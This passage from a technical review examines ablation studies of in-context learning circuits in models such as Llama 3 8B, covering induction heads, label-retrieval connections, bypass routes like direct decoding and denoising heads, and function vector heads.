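Retrieval is the most selective step. Cho and colleagues count a head as an induction head if the total attention from the final colon to the label tokens is more than five times an even share. With four demonstrations and 100 tokens, that threshold is 20%. A "correct" induction head must also put enough attention on labels that match the right answer, which for two classes means more than 10%. Over half of the induction heads fail this test, and the average head spreads its attention over the labels almost at random, but a few are very good. On the conference poster for the same study, one head in layer 31 has a correct rate of 0.95 and another in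 the same layer has 0.00. The test is quite loose. A head that gives the labels 24% of its attention, split evenly between "positive" and "negative", has 12% on the right ones and passes without distinguishing between them.

Most heads probably do badly because the summaries contain a lot besides the class of the text. Position has a large effect, as the similarity figures on the poster show. At layer 24, two different SST-2 sentences that each follow twelve demonstrations have a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). When the same sentence is placed once after twelve demonstrations and once at the start of the prompt, its two vectors have a similarity of only 0.35. A head that compared whole vectors would therefore mostly retrieve nearby labels. To do well, a head has to compare only the part of the vector that matters for the task. The heads that do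 this differ somewhat from task to task, with an overlap between datasets of 0.55 to 0.83, where 1 means identical sets of heads.

All of this locates information and attention. It doesn't show that the model's answers depend on them, which is what the ablations are for.

### The four cuts in Llama 3 8B

The main ablation experiment uses the 8B model and averages over six datasets: SST-2 and MR (two classes each), Financial Phrasebank (three), AGNews (four), SST-5 (five) and TREC (six). They cover film reviews, financial and general news, and question types. The 32.50% for random guessing follows from these class counts. Each dataset contributes 512 test items, and the prompt for each item contains four demonstrations.

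Cho and colleagues zeroed each set of connections in the bottom 8, 16 or 24 layers, or in all 32. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed in brackets by the average change from cutting the same number of random connections.

| Connections cut | Bottom 25% of layers | Bottom 50% | Bottom 75% | All layers | Accuracy with all layers cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.55% |
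| Demonstration text → its forerunner | −4.98 (−0.89) | −15.82 (−1.19) | −23.43 (−3.29) | −30.60 (−1.61) | 37.95% |
| Query text → its forerunner | −13.87 (−0.16) | −21.10 (−0.08) | −24.74 (−0.47) | −28.38 (−0.55) | 40.17% |
| Demonstration forerunner → its label | −2.24 (0.00) | −3.45 (−0.18) | −3.39 (−0.10) | −3.42 (−0.18) | 65.13% |
| Label → query forerunner | −5.14 (+0.03) | −10.03 (−0.08) | −11.36 (0.00) | −10.22 (−0.06) | 58.33% |
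| *For reference: zero-shot* | | | | −17.90 | 50.65% |
| *For reference: random guessing* | | | | −36.05 | 32.50% |

If the three steps formed a simple chain, with each step useless without the others, every cut would do about the same damage, as in the AND case from the toy example. The losses range from 3.42 to 30.60 points, so either the steps are not a simple chain or the cuts do other things besides breaking it, and both seem to be true.

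The columns are also easy to misread, because the cuts always start at the bottom layers. Cutting the query text from its colon in the lower half of the model lowers the score by 21.10 points, and extending the cut to the upper half lowers it by another 7.28. The 7.28 points may not reflect how much encoding the upper half does in the intact model, because with the lower layers cut, the upper layers may extract information that the lower layers would normally supply. Cho and colleagues were surprised by the size of these late losses and took them as a sign of bypass routes, but they could also come from this compensation. Cutting only the upper layers would help to tell the two explanations apart.

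### Retrieval accounts for 57% of the gain, on this mix of prompts

The label-to-query cut is the easiest result in the table to interpret. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstration labels, so this cut cannot damage zero-shot performance. The 10.22 points lost therefore come entirely from the gain that demonstrations provide. This loss is 57% of the gain, as calculated earlier, and leaves 7.68 points.

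Cho and colleagues had expected nothing to be left, because in their account this is the only way information gets from the demonstrations to the query. They attribute what was left to bypasses.

An appendix gives much better evidence that these connections carry labels. The team repeated the cuts on prompts in which the query's correct label never appears. In a two-class task, all four demonstrations then have the wrong label. Llama 3 8B gets only 33.43% on such prompts, far below its zero-shot accuracy. Cutting the label-to-query connections in all layers raises that by 22.95 points, to 56.38%. So the same connections help when the prompt contains the right label and do a lot of harm when it doesn't. Copying labels would produce this pattern, but general damage to the model would not.

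Most of the remaining 7.68-point gain doesn't seem to depend on having the right label in the prompt. With the connections cut, the model scores 58.33% on ordinary prompts and only slightly less, 56.38%, on prompts without the right label. Both are above the zero-shot score.

They also make the 57% figure harder to interpret. Some of the ordinary prompts must lack the right label, since four demonstrations can't cover the six classes of TREC. If the demonstrations are drawn at random from balanced classes, roughly a quarter of all prompts lack it. If that quarter behaves like the prompts in the appendix, the other three quarters would have to average about 80% intact and 59% after the cut, a loss of 21 points out of a gain of 30. The share would be about 72%. This estimate is crude because the missing labels are concentrated in the datasets with many classes, and real classes are not balanced.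 But it suggests that 57% averages over prompts where copying helps a great deal and prompts where it hurts, so a different set of tasks could easily give a different share in the same model.

Cutting only the bottom eight layers causes half of the damage, which is also odd, because one would expect little retrieval based on the text's meaning there. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced a similar circuit in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. One was Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller relative of the model in the table. There, the label tokens' states in the first quarter of the layers carried almost none of the effect of a text's class on the answer, because the model had not yet written the class into them. If Llama 3 8B is similar, the early connections probably carry something simpler, such as which label words the prompt uses.

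### Cutting the text is worse than having no demonstrations

Cutting the connections between the demonstration texts and their colons lowers accuracy to 37.95%, which is 12.70 points below the accuracy with no demonstrations (zero-shot). This happens even though the cut removes only connections that a zero-shot prompt doesn't have.

The likely reason is that the labels are still in the prompt. The colons no longer receive anything directly from the reviews, so the later layers process the prompt as if it were a series of blank colons followed by labels. Cho and colleagues suggest that these layers then match colon with colon and copy whatever label comes next. When the prompt doesn't contain the right label, the same cut reduces accuracy from 33.43% to 2.21%, which fits this explanation very well. Random guessing would be far more accurate, so the model must be choosing labels from the prompt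 almost every time, and all of those labels are wrong.

The loss of 30.60 points therefore has two parts. The model loses the whole benefit of the demonstrations (17.90 points), and the leftover labels then mislead it (12.70 points). The share formula fails here too, giving 171%, so we can't use this result to measure how much of the normal gain the circuit provides. The result is still useful evidence for the circuit, because it suggests that copying continues without the text and that the text makes the copying accurate.

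The query-text cut removes a part that every route shares, so the drop of 28.38 points is not evidence for this circuit over the others. Making the same cut on zero-shot prompts would show how much of the loss is unrelated to demonstrations, which is probably most of it.

### Why cutting the merge costs so little

Cutting the colon-to-label connections, the merging step, lowers performance by only 3.42 points, a third of the loss from cutting retrieval, and leaves 81% of the demonstration gain in place. That loss is small for a step that should make retrieval possible. If the label tokens contained no information about their texts, the query's colon would have no basis for weighting one label above another. The full loss appears once the cut covers half of the layers, so these connections don't seem to matter in later layers.

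One explanation is that the label tokens get their information from somewhere else. Gao and Gao found about twenty heads in the middle layers that attend from the label token directly to the words of its sentence and write the sentence's class into the label token's residual stream. Their demonstrations looked like "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar", with arbitrary labels that the model could not have learned in training.

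They have good evidence that the model uses this information. In Qwen3-4B, they replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept its label. This reduced the model's margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, by 2.87 nats. They then went back to the original prompt and replaced only the label tokens' keys (the vectors that attention matches against) in layers 21 to 29 with those from the altered prompt, which reduced the margin by 2.35 nats. Swapping in a different sentence of the same class changed it by only 0.08 nats. So the label token stores the class of its text, and later heads use it for matching. This is the core of what Cho and colleagues proposed. If Llama 3 8B also reads the class directly from the words, their cut blocked only one of two ways to merge, and 3.42 points understates the importance of merging.

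Cho and colleagues argue against this direct path because, if label tokens could read the text themselves, cutting the text from the colons would do less damage. That is a fair point, but their own table also has a result that counts against the path through the colon. If the summary had to travel from the colon to the label, cutting that connection should do a lot of damage, but it does little. Neither path explains both results by itself. The model may use both, or the colon's summary may help through a route that bypasses the label token. Cutting the label off from both the text and the colon at the same time would help distinguish these explanations.

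The other explanation is that the retrieval cut removes more than retrieval. Over half of the induction heads don't favour the correct labels, so much of what they copy can't depend on a good match. This copying could still help, for instance by making the model less biased towards a label word that is common in ordinary text. It doesn't depend on a merged summary, so it would survive the merging cut. In that case the 57% comes from the label connections as a whole, and the three-step circuit accounts for only part of it. If the circuit is credited only with what depends on the colon-to-label connections, its share would be 3.42/17.90, or 19%.

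### Does the circuit dominate?

Cho and colleagues infer that the circuit matters because each cut hurts accuracy much more than a random cut of the same size, and that it dominates because the damage is serious. They state a more cautious aim for the experiment, which is to show that the circuit "dominates or at least participates". The poster calls the three steps "essential".

The results clearly support the claim that the circuit participates in in-context learning, even though the random control is weak. The label-to-query connections lower accuracy on one type of prompt and raise it on another, as label copying predicts, and this evidence doesn't depend on the control.

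Calling the circuit essential overstates the results for Llama 3 8B. The model keeps 43% of its demonstration gain without the label-to-query connections and 81% without the colon-to-label connections. The two text cuts do destroy the gain, but neither shows that this particular circuit is necessary, because one also disables every other route and the other makes the remaining labels misleading.

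The retrieval result is different for Falcon 7B. The model scores 65.27% with four demonstrations and 60.99% without, a gain of only 4.28 points. Cutting the label-to-query connections in all layers lowers accuracy by 5.92 points, to slightly below zero-shot, so here the connections do look necessary for the gain. The merging cut lowers accuracy by 1.27 points and the demonstration-text cut by 29.10. However, the gain is so small that each cut's share of it is unreliable. With 3,072 test items, sampling error is nearly 0.9 points on each accuracy, a large fraction of 4.28. Even the random control was unstable in one case, where cutting random connections in the bottom quarter of Falcon raised accuracy by 1.72 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.94.

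Cho and colleagues did not test whether the circuit is sufficient on its own. They never disabled everything else, and they list rebuilding the behaviour from a minimal set of heads as future work. Gao and Gao ran such a test on their related circuit, but they replaced the other heads' outputs only at the query position. The full model still computed the label tokens' representations, so the test covers reading from the labels but not merging.

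That leaves the largest share as the most defensible meaning of "dominating" here. The label-to-query connections account for 57% of the gain in Llama 3 8B, more than everything that remains after the cut. Gao and Gao took two prompts that differ in the class of a sentence and moved the outputs of twenty label-reading heads from one to the other. This reproduced about 60% of the difference in the model's margin in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3-3B, and about half in Llama 3.2 3B. The agreement between 57% and 60% is partly a coincidence, since one is a share of the accuracy that demonstrations add and the other a share of the difference between two prompts. But both studies find that reading from the labels accounts for a large part of the effect, and that the size of that part depends on the model.

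The claim also covers only a narrow range of cases. The main table describes one model with 8 billion parameters, but most of the evidence for the individual steps comes from a model almost nine times larger, which has no such table. All six tasks are sentence classification with single-word labels, the setting that suits copying best because the answer is usually in the prompt.

Cho and colleagues give an example where the correct label isn't in the demonstrations. The demonstrations match three people with the labels "Singer", "Politician" and "Researcher", and the query is Michael Jordan. Llama 3 70B gives "Athlete" 89% of the probability across the four occupations without demonstrations and close to 100% with them. Yet the final token attends little to the labels in the layer where retrieval is normally strongest. This is a single example, and the probability was already high without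 demonstrations, but they still helped with a label that the model could not copy from them.

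## Routes that reach the answer without the main circuit

Llama 3 8B keeps 43% of its demonstration gain when every connection from the labels to the final colon is cut. Cho and colleagues, in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, suggest three other routes to the answer. In direct decoding, the output layer decodes the answer directly from the summary of the query. In shortcut induction, the model copies results it computed at earlier colons to the final colon. The third possibility is that several copies of the three-step circuit run in parallel. They call these "some possible bypasses" and leave a full list to future work.

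Only direct decoding and shortcut induction could explain the remaining 43%. Parallel copies use different heads and layers but the same connections between tokens, so cutting the label connections in all layers cuts every copy. Copies could only explain why a model still works after losing particular heads or a few layers.

### Direct decoding

Because the residual stream is a sum, the score that the output layer gives a label is a sum too. If $u_y$ is the output layer's vector for label $y$, then (again ignoring rescaling)

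$$\text{logit}_y = u_y\cdot e + \sum_{\ell} u_y\cdot\Big(\sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big).$$

Heads that read the query and heads that copy labels add separate terms to the model's output, so the query-reading heads can still push the output towards "positive" when the label-copying heads add nothing.

Llama 3 8B beats guessing by 18 points without demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has no labels to copy, so those points must come through a route like this one. This zero-shot ability explains none of the gain from demonstrations unless demonstrations also make the route work better.

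Cho and colleagues tested direct decoding in Llama 3 8B with few-shot prompts from SST-2. They applied the model's output layer to the residual stream at the final colon after each layer. Accuracy jumps from chance to nearly 100% around layer 18 of 32, and is higher at some intermediate layers than at the end. This is weak evidence for a bypass, because they found that the jump comes only after all three steps of the main circuit have run. By then the stream may already contain copied labels, so the test bypasses the last layers but not the circuit. Repeating it with the label connections cut would show what the query's summary contributes on its own.

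They also read the final colon's stream in Llama 3 70B in two ways, with the model's own output layer and with the centroid classifier:

| Where the stream is read | Output layer | Centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 34 of 80 | 49.29% | 84.27% |
| Last layer | 66.19% | 83.24% |

Random guessing gives 32.50%, so the output layer's accuracy at layer 34 is about half as far above guessing as the full model's. The centroid classifier does much better, at 84.27%, and stopping at layer 34 to use it makes the model 2.38 times as fast, which could be useful in practice. But the model doesn't contain a centroid classifier, so this accuracy is very weak evidence about how the model answers.

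The two methods can disagree completely about the same vector. Take two classes whose average states are $c_+$ and $c_-$. The classifier picks the nearer average, which means that it answers "positive" for a state $h$ when

$$(c_+-c_-)\cdot h > \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert c_+\rVert^2-\lVert c_-\rVert^2\big),$$

whereas the output layer favours "positive" when $(u_+-u_-)\cdot h > 0$. If good and bad reviews differ only in a direction perpendicular to $u_+-u_-$, the classifier can be perfect while the output layer can't tell them apart. Even if the direction is right, the output layer may give every review the same answer because its threshold is wrong, whereas the classifier gets its threshold from the training texts.

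This problem does occur in the bottom row of the table, where the two methods score 17 points apart on the same vectors and no later layers could use the extra information. Some of that gap may come from the classifier's larger set of labelled examples, from which it can learn where SST-5 draws the line between "good" and "great". A high classifier score doesn't mean that the model uses the information the classifier reads.

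Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, make the same objection to relying on such classifiers. They instead change the information passing through a connection and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Better evidence that the model uses this route

No single connection cut isolates direct decoding, because direct decoding and the main circuit both need the summary of the query. The closest substitute is to remove the copying and measure the accuracy that remains, ideally on prompts without the correct label. On such prompts, as the previous section described, the label cut raised accuracy from 33.43% to 56.38% in Llama 3 8B and from 27.41% to 56.67% in Falcon 7B, so something other than direct copying must be supplying the right answer.

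In Falcon, the result is still 4 points below zero-shot accuracy, so zero-shot ability is enough to explain it. In Llama, the result is almost 6 points above zero-shot accuracy, so the demonstrations must be helping in some way that requires neither the right label in the prompt nor a direct connection from the labels to the final colon.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt found a similar conflict between two sources of an answer in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They decoded predictions from a model's intermediate layers after correct and false demonstrations. The model behaved much the same in both cases up to a "critical layer", after which accuracy with false demonstrations fell steadily. Ablating late heads that copy false labels reduced the fall. This is what we would expect if the model first forms an answer that depends little on the labels, and copying then overrides it.

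How could demonstrations improve an answer that doesn't come from their labels? One way is to change how the model processes the query's text. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, offer a way to test this. They split a head's output at any query position into

$$u = w\,u' + b,$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of its attention that falls outside them, and $b$ is what it reads from them. The split is exact for each prompt. They then averaged $w$ and $b$ over 32 prompts and added the demonstrations' effect back into zero-shot runs, at every position or only at some.

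On a reversal task in Qwen3-4B, doing this at all positions gave 39.06% accuracy, compared with 0% zero-shot and 43.75% with real demonstrations. Excluding the positions of the query's words reduced accuracy to 8.59%. On translation, excluding them made no difference. So demonstrations can help by changing how the model processes the query, but this depends on the task. The eight tasks did not include sentiment classification. A direct test for Llama 3 8B would cut the connections from the demonstrations to the query's review while leaving those to the final colon intact.

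### Bias from the prompt template

The first term in the logit formula, $u_y\cdot e$, depends only on the forerunner token. If the token's embedding favours "positive" over "negative", the term adds the same push towards "positive" for every review. This is also direct decoding, but the decoded information is irrelevant to the task.

To look for this effect, Cho and colleagues replaced the colon in SST-2 prompts for Llama 3 8B with various other tokens. When applying the output layer directly to a token's embedding favoured one label, the model's final predictions were biased towards the same label. The bias disappeared after contextual calibration, which corrects for the model's label preference on a prompt with no query.

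This is consistent with direct decoding from the embedding but doesn't establish it, because every layer also processes the forerunner and could pass on a bias or create its own. Changing the token also has other effects. In a separate test of templates, replacing the colon with "positive" lowered SST-2 accuracy from 91.60% to 71.48%, but replacing it with "hello" also lowered it, to 78.91%, so most of the loss may come from putting an odd word there. A cleaner experiment would leave the prompt and all the layers unchanged and subtract only $u_y\cdot e$ from the final score.

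### Denoising heads

Demonstrations could also help the model pick out the right information from the query. *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, proposes that the last token's state contains answers to many possible tasks and that demonstrations help filter out the wrong ones. Without demonstrations, a model given "Donald Trump, label:" may continue with "President" when the intended answer was "Male".

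They identify the heads responsible in three stages:

1. They train a filter on zero-shot prompts. It squeezes the last token's state through a few dimensions, and the training adjusts it until the model gives the right label. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose states have 2,048 dimensions, a filter with at most two was enough to improve SST-2 accuracy greatly.
2. They take few-shot prompts and measure how much of the variation between their states passes through an eight-dimensional filter. With $H$ for the states and $W$ for the filter, this is $\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(HW)\rVert_*/\lVert\mathrm{Cov}(H)\rVert_*$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The measure rises with more demonstrations, mostly in the middle and late layers.
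3. They ablate one head at a time. If the measure falls by more than 5%, they call the head a denoising head.

Few of these heads are also induction heads. One head that the team examined closely attends from the last token almost entirely to the words of the query, especially those that express sentiment. The demonstrations presumably influence this head indirectly, by changing the last token's state, which in turn changes which words the head attends to. If so, these heads belong to the direct route, and they show how demonstrations could improve that route without label copying.

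Cho, Yang and colleagues zeroed all the denoising heads they had found, using prompts with eight demonstrations. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Each figure is an average over six datasets.

| Model and prompts | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 71.02% | 55.04% | 67.29% |
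| Llama 3.2 1B, correct label missing | 14.54% | 1.06% | 10.65% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 77.63% | 72.05% | 76.38% |
| Llama 3 8B, correct label missing | 21.66% | 7.52% | 18.94% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary | 73.97% | 68.41% | 74.31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, correct label missing | 23.49% | 11.59% | 26.82% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, ordinary | 77.24% | 75.57% | 77.28% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, correct label missing | 48.70% | 37.51% | 46.32% |

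These accuracies are not comparable with those from the three-step circuit, because here the model has to rank the right label first out of its whole vocabulary, while the earlier study only compared the labels with one another. This difference is the main reason Llama 3 8B's zero-shot accuracy is 7.65% here and 50.65% in the earlier study.

The heads clearly matter when the correct label is missing from the prompt. On ordinary prompts the effect is smaller, and in the Instruct model it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cho, Yang and colleagues go further and argue that induction heads and denoising heads together explain almost all of in-context learning, with "no significant bypasses", because accuracy falls to nearly zero when they ablate the denoising heads on prompts without the correct label.

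Ablating the identified denoising heads brings accuracy near zero only in the 1B model. Llama 3 8B keeps about a third of its accuracy, and the Instruct model keeps about three quarters. The search for these heads covered only some of the layers in the larger models (7 of 32 in Llama 3 8B), so heads it missed could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

More importantly, even a score of exactly zero would not rule out other routes, because the induction heads are still running and every label they can copy on these prompts is wrong. Another route could be contributing to the right answer but be outweighed by the copying. Testing for it would require removing the copying as well.

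Results also vary widely between datasets. The average of 7.52% left in Llama 3 8B is close to the zero-shot average of 7.65% only by coincidence. On the film-review dataset MR, the ablated model still gets 33.69%, against 0% zero-shot, while on SST-2 it gets 2.83%, against 17.38% zero-shot. On a sixth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is subjective, the intact model already scores 0% when the right label is missing, so no ablation could lower its score.

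Denoising probably doesn't explain every few-shot task either. When the team trained filters for the country-to-capital task, none beat the zero-shot baseline. The team suggests this is because every country has a different capital, so the model can't discard what distinguishes one country from another, whereas it can discard differences between reviews when it sorts thousands of them into two classes.

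### Shortcut induction

A few-shot prompt contains shorter few-shot prompts. In the sentiment prompt, the third colon comes after two complete demonstrations and the review "the cast deserved a better script". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the stream at that colon is the same as if the prompt ended there, and it includes the model's prediction for that review. The final colon could attend to the third and copy this prediction. Information would then go from an early label to the third colon and then to the final one, avoiding the direct connection that the label cut removes.

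The stored prediction is for a different review, so copying it helps only if the final colon attends to a colon whose review resembles its own, or if the copied information is more general, such as the fact that the answer should be a sentiment word.

Cho and colleagues tested the route by disconnecting all the forerunners from one another. Doing this in every layer lowered accuracy by 1.56 points, which they took as confirmation. In the main experiment, which used Llama 3 8B, the demonstrations add 17.90 points. If the test used the same model, which they do not state, the loss would be about 9% of that gain.

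A loss of 1.56 points is a very small effect to base a mechanism on. If this experiment also used 3,072 test items, the loss is a net 48 correct answers. Whether that is more than noise depends on how many answers changed in either direction. If 300 changed, 48 would be nearly three standard errors, but if 1,000 changed, it would be only one and a half. There is no random control for this cut. The loss also shrinks from 1.30 points when the bottom quarter of the layers is cut to 0.75 when the bottom half is, which suggests an uncertainty of at least half a point.

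The results by layer are a bigger problem for the interpretation. The model can't copy a result from a colon until it has computed one there, and in Llama 3 8B the answer becomes readable only around layer 18. But cutting only the bottom quarter of the layers accounts for 1.30 of the 1.56 points lost. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from layers where the earlier colons can't yet contain a finished prediction.

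Cho and colleagues report that most heads in layer 2 of Llama 3 70B attend to separators, and they suggest that the model uses this attention to divide the prompt into demonstrations. Cutting the early connections between colons would interfere with that too. Bakalova and colleagues raise the same problem about zeroing connections to and from the forerunner in general, because it also removes the information that the prompt follows a template.

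In Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what connections carried instead of zeroing them. The replacement keys and values came from a prompt that had the same separators but random words everywhere else. They replaced all connections involving the separators before the final one, in every head and layer. This did little harm on any of their five tasks, which included country to capital and present to past tense, especially with ten demonstrations. So these separators don't need to carry results on these tasks, though they may need to signal that a template is present.

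That suggests shortcut induction isn't necessary, but it doesn't rule the route out. Label information could still reach the end of the prompt directly, so a redundant shortcut would go unnoticed. The two studies also used different templates and models. The key test for the leftover gain in Llama 3 8B is to cut the forerunner and label connections together, ideally cutting the forerunner connections only in the upper half of the model.

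### An implicit steering head

While ablating the heads of Llama 3.2 1B one by one, Cho, Yang and colleagues noticed a "very significant drop in accuracy" when they removed a single head, number 11 in layer 6. This head attends between the same positions, from the final colon almost exclusively to earlier colons.

They think that the head collects the state of each earlier colon and combines these states into an updated representation of the task. They call it an implicit steering head because other researchers have deliberately inserted a colon's state into another prompt to make the model do the task, a technique known as steering. This process would also help explain why more demonstrations improve accuracy, although they say this needs more work.

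The large drop for this head is more interesting than the 1.56-point change from the forerunner cut, but the account of what the head carries is a guess based on where it attends. The head appears to attend to earlier copies of the current token at every position, not just where the model answers. Each demonstration in the template also has a colon after "sentence" or "review", where the model hasn't yet read the text and can't have predicted its label. And layer 6 comes before most of the denoising, so the colon positions may not hold much of a result yet.

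An experimenter could test whether the head copies answers or carries information about the task by changing the values it reads. The values at the earlier colons would be replaced with those from another sentiment prompt where the model predicted the opposite labels. If the final answer flips, the head copies answers. If it flips only when the labels themselves change, or if accuracy falls only when the values come from a different task, the head is more likely to carry information about the task.

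### Parallel copies of the circuit

From where they detect each step, Cho and colleagues infer that several instances of the three steps might be spread over different heads and layers, with one set of heads merging and retrieving and another doing the same a few layers later. The steps overlap instead of following one another, and one layer can contain heads of different kinds. They expect more overlap in models with many heads per layer and few layers.

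Overlap isn't evidence of separate copies, because one circuit with many heads would look the same. What makes copies separate is that each retrieval head depends on its own merging head. Suppose there are two merging heads, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and two retrieval heads, $R_1$ and $R_2$, each of strength 1. Two separate copies would produce a signal of $M_1R_1+M_2R_2$. In a single pooled circuit, each retrieval head reads what both merging heads wrote, which gives $(M_1+M_2)(R_1+R_2)$. Cutting one head of each kind distinguishes the two:

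| Heads cut | Signal left, separate copies | Signal left, pooled circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| $M_1$ and $R_1$ | 50% | 25% |
| $M_1$ and $R_2$ | 0% | 25% |

If the circuit has separate copies, the effect of ablating two heads depends heavily on whether they belong to the same copy. The effects of real heads won't multiply this cleanly, but a large difference between ablating two heads from the same copy and two from different copies would be good evidence for separate copies. None of the studies above made this comparison. Pooling seems more natural, since all merging heads write into the same residual stream at the label token, but copies could stay separate if they wrote in different directions.

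Existing ablations give only limited evidence about whether a model contains independent copies of the main circuit. In Llama 3 8B, cutting the label connections in the bottom half of the layers does about as much damage as cutting them in all layers, so an independent copy that does its retrieval in the upper half is unlikely. Xiong and colleagues found that the effect of demonstrations depends on a small set of layers and positions that differs between tasks, and that removing the effect at most other places, one at a time, makes almost no difference. But if two copies could each produce the answer alone, removing either one would also make no difference, so these results can't rule out copies.

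| Route | Path | Cut that would isolate it | Measured effect | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decoding | Query text → final colon → output layer | None alone, since the main circuit needs the same summary; remove all label copying and see what remains | Llama 3 8B scores 56.38% without the right label in the prompt once the label connections are cut | How much demonstrations improve this route by changing how the model reads the query |
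| Template bias | Forerunner's embedding → output layer | Subtract the embedding's term from the final scores | Predictions lean the same way as the embedding | The subtraction itself |
| Denoising heads | Query words → final colon, with the demonstrations influencing which words | Zero the heads | Llama 3 8B loses 5.58 points on ordinary prompts and 14.14 when the right label is missing | The same ablation with copying removed |
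| Shortcut induction | Labels → earlier colons → final colon | Connections between forerunners, upper layers only | 1.56 points lost with all layers cut | A matched control, and a joint cut with the label connections |
| Implicit steering head | Earlier colons → final colon, through one head | Zero head 11 in layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B | A large drop in accuracy | Whether the head carries answers, the task or something else |
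| Parallel copies | Same tokens as the main circuit, different heads and layers | Matched and crossed cuts of merging and retrieval heads | None | Whether separate copies exist |

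## Induction heads against function vector heads

Cutting connections shows which token positions the answer depends on, but not what the heads at those positions compute. A head that attends from the final colon to the labels could be copying one of them or identifying the task. Other studies therefore sort heads by what they seem to do, remove many of one kind at once, and compare the damage. Until 2024 these studies mostly pointed to induction heads, but a direct comparison in 2025 pointed to function vector heads. Their results differ partly because they measured different things and chose their heads in different ways.

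### Small models and a score based on loss

The case for induction heads began with Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}.$$

Yin and Steinhardt chose the name to distinguish this measure from few-shot accuracy. They also reversed its sign so that a higher number means more in-context learning. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumps from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a short window early in training, when induction heads also appear.

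A correlation doesn't show that induction heads cause in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from models of one to six layers. In models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In models with MLPs, they considered the ablations only suggestive, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing individual heads don't simply add up. They did no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

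Removing most of the other heads raised the score. The proposed explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, which gives a score of 0.4. An ablation that damages general knowledge might raise the two losses to 3.4 and 2.8. The model is now worse at both positions, but the score rises to 0.6 because late in the text the model can make up for some of the damage by using the context.

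The score also hardly depends on model size. After the early jump, a two-layer model and a model of 13 billion parameters are both near 0.4 nats. The larger model predicts every token better, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. Few-shot ability improves greatly with scale, so a measure that is about the same for both models can't be tracking it very well.

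### Finding and inserting a function vector

In 2023, Todd and colleagues and, independently, Hendel and colleagues proposed function vectors as a mechanism for in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt score heads with the shuffled-label method of Todd and colleagues. Let $\bar a^t$ be the average output of head $a$ on correctly labelled prompts for task $t$, $\tilde p$ a prompt broken by shuffling its labels, and $f(p)[y]$ the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$ on prompt $p$. The head's function vector score is

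$$S_{FV}(a\mid\tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

averaged over prompts and tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top-scoring heads $\mathcal A$,

$$FV_t = \sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^t .$$

Yin and Steinhardt tested function vectors on 40 tasks, adding each one to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers while the model read prompts with shuffled labels. In most of their 12 models, this restored most of the accuracy the model has with correct labels. The exception was Pythia 2.8B, possibly because its heads are unusually small for a model of its size.

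The insertion shows that the vector is enough to specify the task for the later layers, but the intact model may not depend on these heads, because it might have other ways to identify the task.

There is also no natural boundary between function vector heads and the rest. Yin and Steinhardt follow Todd and colleagues in taking the top 2% of heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) applies the same search to newer models but adjusts the number to the model, using 20 heads for Gemma 2 2B and 50 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or about 5% of the latter's heads.

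### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova ran some of the missing ablations on Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They scored each head on repeated random sequences by how strongly it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with those heads' average outputs on ordinary English text, and measured few-shot accuracy. As a control, they ablated randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

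The most informative tasks use patterns whose labels the model can't know in advance. In the repetition task, a sequence like "A B A B" has the label "Foo", and four random letters have the label "Bar". In a word task, the label depends on whether the prompt pairs a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession. Without demonstrations, the models get about 50% on both tasks, so nearly all of their accuracy above chance comes from the demonstrations. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations. In the blocked-pattern column, the heads stay in place but can't attend to tokens that followed something similar earlier in the prompt.

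| Model and task | Share of heads | Intact | Induction heads removed | Only their pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, repetition | 1% | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, repetition | 3% | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs | 1% | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, word pairs | 3% | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
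| InternLM2 20B, repetition | 1% | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
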